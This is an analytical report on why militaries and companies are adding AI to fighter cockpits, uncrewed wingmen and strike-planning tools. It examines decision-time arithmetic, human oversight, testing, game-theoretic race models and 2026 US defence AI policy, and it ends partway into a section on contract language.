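# Military and commercial motives for AI in cockpits and decision support, and their effect on research and oversight

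## What the systems do and who pays for them

Military aviation has relied on computers for decades to steer missiles, hold aircraft steady and sort radar returns. Air forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), here mostly software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by engineers, to fighter cockpits, uncrewed jets and the command posts where staff plan air strikes. Officers want it because combat leaves little time to decide, and they expect the faster side to win. Companies build it to win contracts and keep pace with rivals, and in civil aviation also to cut crew costs. Critics fear that both motives pull money and talent towards speed and away from the slower work of making sure the software is safe and people can control it.

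### Three kinds of system

Much of the argument about military AI is confused because people use "AI" for very different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) goes through the military uses one by one and argues that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. Three kinds matter most here.

A cockpit decision aid gives a pilot information, warnings or recommendations in flight, which the pilot may accept or reject. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35 fighter, announced a flight test of one such aid in Project Overwatch (Lockheed Martin, 2026). An F-35 picks up signals from radars and other emitters, and their source is often unclear. In the test, an onboard machine-learning model identified some of these unclear sources and showed its identifications on the pilot's display. According to The Jerusalem Post, the pilot still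 reviews that output and bears full responsibility for the final decision.

Mission autonomy is software that turns a broad order into manoeuvres and tactics without step-by-step human control. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A Fury, one of the uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its crewed fighters. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that software on the Fury interpreted the orders and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, without the pilot flying it by remote control.

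Staff in command posts also use decision-support systems. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH 3, software drew up courses of action, which are plans for which aircraft go where, by what route, and with how much fuel and risk. Staff could then choose among them. US commands already use a related system, the Maven Smart System, to find targets and plan strikes.

Software in a cockpit can provide either decision support or mission autonomy. Wood and colleagues describe a test of mission autonomy in which Centaur, a system from the German firm Helsing, took full control of a Gripen E fighter and fought a second, piloted Gripen while a person on board supervised. The Spanish fighter pilot Rafael Ichaso set out three options in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The software can advise while the pilot flies, fly while the pilot runs the battle, or advise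 most of the time and take the controls in an emergency. Ichaso thought the advisory role was the most likely for the time being, and found it hard to imagine a pilot managing a battle as a passenger.

### How much time there is to decide

Two fighters flying straight at each other, each at 600 mph, approach at a combined 1,200 mph, or about 1,760 feet a second. If they start five nautical miles apart (roughly 30,400 feet), they meet in about 17 seconds.

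The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), a guidance paper from the US civil aviation regulator, lists typical times for a pilot to avoid another aircraft. Seeing the object takes 0.1 seconds, recognising it as an aircraft takes 1.0, realising that the two are on a collision course takes 5.0, and choosing left or right takes 4.0. The pilot's muscles then take 0.4 seconds to respond and the aircraft takes 2.0. The total is 12.5 of the 17 seconds available, in which the two fighters would cover 22,000 of their 30,400 feet.

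These figures are for collision avoidance and apply only loosely to combat. A fighter pilot who expects an enemy and has him on radar should recognise him sooner, but must also work out who he is and decide whether to fire. The breakdown is still useful because 10 of the 12.5 seconds are decision time, the period between receiving information and making a choice. Faster software could shorten that period, but not the two seconds the airframe takes to respond.

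Military writers usually describe this sequence with the OODA loop, devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter observes the situation, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. If one side completes the cycle faster, the other keeps reacting to a situation that no longer exists. The FAA's table fits the loop fairly well: 0.1 seconds of observing, 6 of orienting, 4 of deciding and 2.4 of acting. Boyd put great weight on orientation, and a pilot who runs the loop quickly with a wrong picture of the enemy makes mistakes sooner. Project Overwatch is meant to speed up orientation. A planning tool such as the one in DASH 3 works mainly on the decision, since it produces the options that somebody picks from.

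The 17-second figure depends heavily on distance. At 40 nautical miles the same two aircraft have about 138 seconds, which is tight but leaves time for a second look at the display. Pilots in a long-range missile fight also have more to work out in that time, including relative heights, speeds and the range of each side's weapons.

Strike planning happens on a different timescale. In DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, while the software took less than one, according to Nellis Air Force Base. An officer in the same account described the gain as "up to 90% faster", which would reduce 19 minutes to about two, so the figures are best treated as approximate. Saving 18 minutes matters a lot when the target is a missile launcher that is about to drive off, but much less when crews still need hours to arm the aircraft and fly to the target. Claims that AI speeds up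 war therefore need evidence that thinking, rather than sensing or travel, was the slow step.

An airliner in cruise is at the far end of the range. The autopilot holds course and height for hours, and most faults leave the crew time to use a checklist and talk. One exception is an alert from the traffic-alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which watches for nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. The pilots then have seconds to respond. Rosenkrans (2011) put the number of units in use at about 25,000, on civil and some military flights. Cockpit aids for decisions made in seconds are therefore long established and common in civil flying.

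### Overseeing a machine

Human oversight means a person's real ability to understand, check, correct or stop what a system recommends or does. Some systems need a person to approve each action. Others act by themselves while a person supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. Sometimes there is no human oversight at all. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, for example, sells a module that keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut off the operator.

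One aircraft can mix these degrees. The Fury works out its own manoeuvres, but when the Air Force fired a missile from one at a simulated target in July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans kept oversight of the weapon's release. Human control therefore has to be assessed for each function rather than for the drone as a whole. US policy does not fix the degree of control. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an earlier government paper in which officials called "appropriate" a flexible term.

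Formal approval can also mean little, because a pilot with four seconds to press a button can check almost nothing. People with plenty of time still make two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice in favour of one's own judgment.

An officer can trust a planning tool too much or too little. Suppose the tool gets 90 of 100 plans right. An officer who accepts them all lets 10 bad plans through. An officer who distrusts the tool and rejects 20 plans at random will, on average, stop 2 bad plans and lose 18 good ones. To be useful, the officer must reject bad plans at a higher rate than good ones. That takes time, skill and some understanding of how the tool reached its answer, and putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any of these.

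With decision support, Wood and colleagues worry about automation bias and about how the presentation of options steers a choice that formally remains with the person. With uncrewed wingmen, they worry that each extra aircraft takes more of the human commander's attention, and that the commander's colleagues may begin to see the human as the bottleneck. Lockheed Martin (2026) makes the opposite case for the AI agents it tested on the X-62, an experimental jet, arguing that pilots who delegate complex tasks gain attention for tactics. Both could be right, depending on the number of aircraft and the quality of the software.

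### Testing, certification and two sorts of research

Militaries test and evaluate systems before and after they enter service to find out whether they work and are safe. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Pentagon's directive requires the armed services to test under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and to retest when they change the system. Machine learning makes retesting harder because models can change so quickly. During Project Overwatch, engineers labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. This helps if an enemy switches on an unfamiliar radar, but it also means that an aircraft may fly with a different version of the model from the one tested earlier that day.

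In civil aviation, an authority certifies that an aircraft or piece of equipment meets its safety rules. A defence ministry judges equipment that it has ordered itself and often wants soon, whereas the civil authority does not buy the product or need it for combat. The Pentagon has a separate office for operational testing, but its testers and buyers work for the same secretary.

Research divides in a similar way, into capability research, which aims to make a system faster, more accurate or able to do more, and assurance research, which aims to make a system reliable, understandable and safe, or to show that it is. For a planning tool, capability research might get it to produce a plan in 30 seconds, while assurance research might find out which of its plans contain a fault that a tired officer would miss. Assurance research is needed. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that experimental planning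 algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors, although the DASH 3 team saw no invented facts in its software's output.

Spending on capability and spending on assurance are hard to separate. Lockheed Martin plans to extend the training of its F-35 model to improve "reliability and accuracy", which could reasonably be classified as either. Demand for assurance also comes from within the military. The Pentagon's directive makes its research chief responsible for setting research priorities that include new methods of testing autonomous weapons.

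### Buyers and sellers

Defence ministries are the main buyers. They hope to make decisions faster, put fewer pilots at risk and field more aircraft than they have pilots to fly. The US Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready uncrewed wingmen by 2032 and eventually 1,000. Its secretary, Troy Meink, described the October test as proof of what industry and the service can do together when they focus on "delivering capability to the warfighter at unprecedented speed". He meant the speed of buying and building, which a ministry may want even for a system that does not need to make quick decisions in combat.

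Established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing want to keep their aircraft already in service attractive. New software for the F-35, for example, helps protect the value of a fleet of more than 1,300 jets. Newer, venture-funded firms have no such fleet and need a way into the market. Anduril, which builds the Fury, won a production contract in June 2026 alongside the older drone maker General Atomics, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Shield AI sells piloting software rather than aircraft. Its Hivemind software flew several uncrewed jets in formation and through long-range air combat tactics, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Palantir sells platforms that merge data from satellites, radars and other sensors for people on the ground.

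AI laboratories, the companies that train large general-purpose models, offer ministries software that summarises reports and drafts briefings. A ministry is one large customer among many, so the laboratories depend less on any single military contract than a specialist does. Avionics makers supply cockpit electronics to both air forces and airlines, and they gain whenever a regulator makes a new device compulsory. Airlines buy these electronics to prevent accidents, save fuel and, if regulators ever allow it, fly with fewer pilots.

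Some companies pay for demonstrations themselves. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reported that General Atomics funded a flight in which an F-22 pilot commanded the company's Avenger drone. Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* described Project Overwatch as company-led. A firm that spends its own money expects to sell something, so such flights are better evidence of a commercial motive than a press release. The evidence is imperfect because US contractors can recover part of their research costs through overheads on government contracts.

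### Three claims and what would support them

The simplest claim is that military and commercial motives drive investment in these systems. Budget requests, contracts and company spending can support it, especially where money followed soon after a rival or threat appeared. Speeches about urgency are weaker evidence, because buyers and sellers both benefit from sounding urgent. The evidence would also need to rule out another explanation, that machine learning became cheaper and better everywhere and some of this money would have come anyway.

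A stronger claim is that military and commercial motives shape what researchers study. Evidence for this would be records of how spending was divided between capability and assurance over time, or signs that researchers changed topics when a funding programme opened. Total spending alone cannot show it. If civil laboratories with no military funding neglect assurance just as much, the military motive explains little of that neglect.

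The most disputed claim is that these motives affect safety and human oversight, which they could either weaken or strengthen. Haste can shorten tests, but pilots will not use an autonomous wingman they cannot trust, and a company that sells an unsafe device to airlines may never get it certified. Relevant evidence includes testing rules and budgets, experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors under time pressure, and accident records from systems in service. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. The letter is good evidence of concern, but showing harm would require finding a fault that reached the field because someone had cut the test that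 would have caught it.

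## Theory: when competition rewards speed and when it costs safety

The military case for fast decisions, based on Boyd's loop, is that a side that decides sooner acts sooner and therefore wins. Senior officials repeat this as settled fact, but either inference can be wrong. Even when both are right, trying to be faster may reduce safety, and economists and political scientists have built models of when it does.

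### When a faster decision wins

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a missile launcher. Its sensors need 5 minutes to find the launcher, its planners need 19 to choose a course of action (about what people took in DASH 3), and its aircraft need 30 to fly there, for a total of 54 minutes. Software that cuts the decision to 1 minute reduces the total to 36. The decision is then 19 times faster but the strike is only 1.5 times faster, because finding the launcher and flying there still take 35 minutes.

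Whether those 18 minutes matter depends on how long the launcher stays. If it drives off after 45 minutes, the faster planners hit it and the slower ones miss. Both miss if it leaves after 30 minutes, and both hit it if it stays for an hour. The air force could also save 18 minutes by keeping an armed aircraft 12 minutes away, which burns fuel and tires crews but needs no AI. If the nearest base is three hours away, the software saves 18 minutes out of 204, or 9%.

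So speed helps where decision-making is the bottleneck. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies similar reasoning to mobile nuclear launchers. An attacker that knows where the launchers are must still send their locations to its forces and get weapons to the targets, and by then the launchers will have moved.

Financial trading is much closer to a contest of pure speed, because it involves no flying time. In the working paper *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used stock exchange messages that record failed attempts to trade as well as successful ones. They found about one race a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Some military tasks resemble this. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that ships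 and bases already need automatic defences against incoming rockets and missiles. Speed also matters to a pilot choosing which way to turn to avoid a collision, more as it does to a trader than to a strike planner.

A fast decision also has to be good enough. Suppose the software's plans work 80% of the time and the slower human plans 95%. The software is far better against the launcher that leaves after 45 minutes, because the human plan always arrives too late, but the humans are better against one that stays for an hour. In the 45-minute case, the software leaves 9 minutes to spare, which commanders could use for human oversight by having an officer check its plan.

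Exercises could test the claim that the side that decides faster wins. The claim would lose support if one side planned faster than the other, with the same aircraft and sensors, but hit no more targets.

### A race in which precautions cost time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of teams racing to develop the first extremely powerful AI. They meant the model to cover other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage, too.

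Each team has a capability, *c*, its skill at building the system. The model draws it at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

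A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and both start at a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. If one team trims its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because trimming brings a net gain, both teams keep doing it until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and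 the loss are both 0.005.

For *n* teams, the equilibrium is *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. In the example, half of all races end in disaster and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full precautions. Neither team can secure the higher payoff alone, because at full safety a team that trims its precautions slightly still gains 0.01 and loses only 0.005.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for four cases:

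| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. A higher μ, which gives skill more weight in deciding the race, also reduces the danger because teams then gain little by cutting corners.

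Less obviously, teams behave more carefully when they don't know how close the race is. When everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead, so close races are more dangerous. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. If it chose 0.4, the rival could overtake it by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.1, and an almost 10% chance of success is better than losing.

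Much of this depends on disasters hurting everyone equally, but an unreliable combat drone mostly hurts the force that bought it. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider the case where a disaster leaves the losing team with 0.5 instead of nothing. Reworking the first example in the table this way, with neither team knowing any capability, raises the safety level to 0.67 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%, because losing is less bad and teams have less reason to take risks. The model would also be in doubt if teams with close rivals took as many precautions as teams with none, or if careful teams tended to finish first because they had fewer faults to go back and fix.

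### Newer models

Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary the assumptions about who bears the losses from a disaster and how the race unfolds over time. Most concern very advanced general AI, so their results apply to combat aircraft only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms deciding when to deploy a system whose failure would hurt them all equally. Because a firm suffers the same loss whoever deploys, the size of that loss doesn't affect its choice between going first and letting a rival go first. Suppose success is worth 10 to the firm that deploys first, the chance of success is 20%, and every firm loses 50 if the system fails. A firm that expects its rival to deploy has an expected payoff of −38 if it goes first (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50) and −40 if it lets the rival go first. Going first is better by 2, and the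 difference would be the same if each firm stood to lose 5,000. The paper calls the conditions in which firms rush into such losing investments the "suicide region".

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) draws a historical parallel with the US atomic bomb project, whose physicists worried until the first test in 1945 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The paper attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so that fear can't explain the test itself.

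A drone crash harms the drone's owner more than anyone else, so the loss does not cancel out as it does in the shared-disaster models. Those models better fit escalation into a war that neither side wanted.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger starts once the leading firm's capability passes the safety threshold, the level that safety research can handle. Two equally capable firms may both pause when they are slightly past the threshold and race when they are far past it. Under a further condition on how they discount future profits, two firms that start at the threshold race forever. Racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can. But the firms cannot buy faster safety research, so the model doesn't show what happens when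 an air force pays for better testing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which two countries have the option of a moratorium. In its main case, a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, while one that keeps to the moratorium always avoids it. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* works much like enmity in the older model. If *W* is 0.2 and the countries are evenly matched, keeping a joint moratorium is worth 0.9 to each, while breaking it is worth at most 0.85, even if victory is certain. If *W* is 1, keeping it is worth only 0.5, and a country that is confident of winning will break it. Trust matters even when the advantage is small, because a country that expects its rival to race may do better by racing too.

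*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much bleaker result, that rivals push safety down to the minimum. In its model, each side's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That payoff does not fall when a system fails, so the conclusion is almost an assumption.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines when a state would break an agreement, which depends partly on what rivals can see of each other. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, with a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. If others detect cheating quickly, a state that cheats wins about half the time and can expect 0.9, so it keeps the agreement. If it can build a lead in secret and win 80% of the time, it can expect 1.44, so it breaks the agreement. This is compatible with the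 finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge is dangerous, because they considered knowledge of a rival's progress, which tempts a team to gamble when the rival is close behind. Knowing that the rival is keeping its word gives the team less reason to gamble.

### When safety pays for a company

The teams in these models have no customers, courts or regulators. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines companies that have all three. The authors worked at OpenAI, so they were partly describing pressures on their own employer.

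In a market that works well, safety is profitable. Customers who can tell which product is dangerous pay less for it or buy another. A company whose product fails loses its reputation and may have to pay damages, and regulators may respond with burdensome rules. Companies spend money on preventing failures to avoid these costs.

Incentives to make products safe fail when customers can't judge the product. The paper's example is aviation software, whose safety consumers can't directly evaluate. Companies and regulators may not know how safe it is either, since neural networks are hard to interpret. Harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, or exceed what the company could pay. A firm worth $1 billion has at most $1 billion to lose, even if its product could do $10 billion of damage. A defence ministry is a better-informed customer than an airline passenger and can test software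 before buying it, but the civilians near a target picked by planning software are not customers.

Competition makes underinvestment in safety more likely if being first is valuable. A company that tests less gets ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to test less as well. Askell and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen all the time in pharmaceuticals, where being first is also worth a lot, because regulation, liability and customers have set a minimum level of safety that companies can't profitably go below. Civil aviation has such a minimum too, though the Boeing 737 MAX shows that an unsafe design can still enter service.

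They model cooperation as a simple game. Suppose that two avionics firms each earn 10 if both test thoroughly and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the careful firm earns 2. Each firm earns 2 more by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 4 instead of 10. If stricter certification cuts the reward for rushing against a careful rival from 12 to 7, a firm should test thoroughly when it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 40%. Either firm can still rush, but trusting its rival to test now gives it a reason to test too.

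Industries can also police themselves. The paper cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects US nuclear plants. People generally rate it above the chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator with the power to punish.

The theory assumes that the first company to market gains a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. The theory would look weak for cockpit software if firms with close competitors tested as much as firms without them, or if the safer of two competing products usually won the contract.

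### Fear of a faster opponent

Armed forces may also race in how they use their systems. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if rivals let machines decide and the machines turned out to be faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls this a security dilemma. One state automates to protect itself, which makes its rival less secure, so the rival automates too. Both may end up with less control over their forces and no advantage. Stock exchanges faced something similar and now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody can impose a halt on two states at war.

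Horowitz developed an argument of this kind in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same subject, says he examined two properties of autonomous weapons, greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices. His 2026 article extends the argument to nuclear weapons. When AI makes conventional war faster, or leaders believe it does, they fear losing too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. So they decide in advance, by planning to launch as soon as sensors report an attack or by authorizing lower commanders to fire. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he has also warned that a country fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

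The main reply, from Horowitz himself, is that "militaries want their systems to work". Commanders don't want weapons they can't rely on, and political leaders want to keep control of escalation. Difficulty validating AI in critical systems has been a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military. Faster detection of a missile launch could even give leaders more time to think. Horowitz argues that states are most tempted to automate when they doubt they could strike back after a nuclear attack, so he expects North Korea, or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. His account would be wrong if the most secure nuclear powers automated first.

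The reply works only if commanders know which systems are unreliable. Horowitz describes how people trust many technologies too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as they deserve. During the first stage, wanting reliable weapons offers little protection, because commanders think they already have them.

Armed forces have also skipped tests of ordinary aircraft. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. A programme can also be slow overall and still rush a critical step. The F-35 took 25 years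 from conception to operational deployment, but it went into production before its first test flight.

These examples count against the reliability reply because they show that a military can want reliable equipment and still field something it hasn't tested properly. They support the race theory less than they seem to, since the V-22's deadline came from a budget, not from competition with a rival's aircraft. Two aircraft programmes are too few to show whether foreign competition makes militaries more likely to field poorly tested equipment.

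### Is it an arms race?

Scharre accepts that states compete over military AI but objects to calling it an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. Bloomberg Government estimated US defence research spending on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

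That figure supports his point, but the test would miss a fierce race in one small technology. Ten per cent of a $700 billion budget is $70 billion, 14 times the whole AI estimate, so AI spending could have tripled in a year without coming near the threshold. Scharre allows for this by borrowing a looser meaning of "arms race" from biology, where predators and prey evolve to outrun each other, and warns of an "arms race in speed". His objection to the stricter term would fail if AI spending became large enough to drive up whole defence budgets, with each country's increases following the other's.

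CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects on other grounds, arguing that profit drives AI innovation and that the leading companies are not building weapons. This is a fair description of general-purpose AI as a whole, but it fits a military drone maker such as Anduril less well.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and reject the idea of a race, arguing that there is no finish line and a lead doesn't last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise argues that giving up regulation for speed rests on three mistaken assumptions, one of which is that a lead will last. If a lead lasts only four months, it isn't worth cutting safety to get it.

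This argument has two problems. First, companies can still race without a finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that those trying to stay ahead have a reason to hurry as long as the gap is small. Second, some military leads last. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention stealth aircraft, where the advantage lies in factories and in skills that are hard to write down. A rival may copy an uncrewed fighter's software quickly but take longer to copy its airframe.

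Describing AI competition as a race may itself affect how governments behave. Arbel and Tokson argue that a government that says it is in a race invests accordingly, and its rival takes the investment as proof of the race. Scharre advises governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because a rival that believes the claim has a reason to cut its own testing.

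## Official documents on speed and oversight

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has based policy on the claim that there is an AI arms race, a claim Scharre wants governments to drop. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, published his six-page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in it and orders the whole department to become "AI-first". The department issued two companion memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Memoranda like these bind officials and officers but cannot change a law.

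### "Speed wins"

Hegseth's argument is short. Military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He mostly means the speed of fielding and updating software, which is different from decision time. He wants operators' feedback "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Decision time comes in through Agent Network, one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it.)

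The "therefore" holds only if being first brings an advantage. Arbel and Tokson would object that a lead in AI lasts only months. Hegseth could fairly answer that a force that updates every month stays ahead of one that updates every year, even if rivals soon copy each version. But monthly updates keep a force ahead only if the new versions are better than the old ones, which somebody has to check.

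Hegseth then writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he never defines alignment. AI researchers use the word for how far a system pursues the goals that its designers or users intend. A planning tool would be misaligned in this sense if it learned to propose strikes that scored well on its own measure but left crews short of fuel. Hegseth also uses the word loosely. He writes that his order is "aligned with America's AI Action Plan", and he tells officials to make sure that existing AI guidance "aligns with" the memorandum. If he means the technical sense, he is accepting software that sometimes does the wrong thing, but if he means the loose one, he may only be accepting inconsistencies between policy documents. The technical sense fits better because the sentence is about the risks of AI, but he doesn't say which he means.

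Hegseth also doesn't explain how imperfect a system may be, or for which uses, so his ranking covers both a chatbot that drafts leave forms and an agent that proposes targets. He never uses "safety" or "oversight" in the public text. Their absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the memorandum has a classified annex and left the department's older rules on autonomous weapons in force.

Monthly reports put the ranking into practice. The Chief Digital and AI Office must devise measures of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for the seven projects, and rank a longer list of projects "by speed and impact". It must also measure how much people use each system and its "mission impact", and Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on those two measures. Mission impact could include accuracy, but he doesn't ask for an error rate or a count of the bad recommendations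 operators catch. Suppose one planning tool gets monthly updates and staff accept 98% of its plans, while another gets quarterly updates and staff reject 10% of its plans after checking them. The first would score better on speed and use, even if automation bias explained the entire difference in acceptance rates.

The memorandum's best-known deadline is for the latest commercial models, which Hegseth wants in use within 30 days of public release. He makes this "a primary procurement criterion", so a laboratory that can't keep up may lose business. The target solves a real problem. If a laboratory releases a model every three months and the department takes six months to approve each one, its staff always work two versions behind. With a 30-day process, they have the newest model for two months out of every three. But within those 30 days, someone must connect the model to military data,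 secure it and check whether its advice on military tasks is still sound. The laboratory can't fully test the soundness of that advice itself, since it may never have seen the data or the tasks.

### Testing, waivers and the test office

Hegseth's sentence about testing can be read in two ways. He wants to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, hiring and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. He could mean that the department should remove whatever delays testing, for example by building more test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing itself among the inhibiting policies. His instruction to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" also supports this second reading.

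The department's research chief must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, meaning one set by the department rather than by an act of Congress. It cannot waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons programmes before full production. However, much AI software is not a major weapons programme, and the department wrote most of the rules for it.

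The research chief, Emil Michael, is responsible for overseeing test standards and reliability assessments for autonomous weapons, and he also sets up the board that can waive those standards. That could work well if he knows which tests are redundant. Michael has said publicly that "speed defines victory in the AI era", GovCIO reported.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the department had carried out by late 2026. The speed metrics go to the deputy secretary and the research chief each month, and Hegseth did not order anyone to publish them or the board's waivers. Other steps are public, such as the Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer that Hegseth announced on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new command is evidence that the department is committed, but it doesn't show whether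 anyone skipped a test.

Hegseth had begun to cut testing staff before the memorandum. In May 2025 he reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether the equipment they buy works in realistic conditions. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes properly.

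The official reason has some merit, because the services run most tests themselves and the office mainly approves plans and evaluates results. But a service that has waited years for a new aircraft is not a neutral judge of it. The office also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, which could count as non-statutory work because a departmental directive assigns that duty. Halving the staff reduced the office's capacity to check tests independently. To show that testing got worse, critics would need more evidence, such as a fall in the number of test plans the office examined closely or a fault that it missed.

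### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic

Hegseth also wants AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

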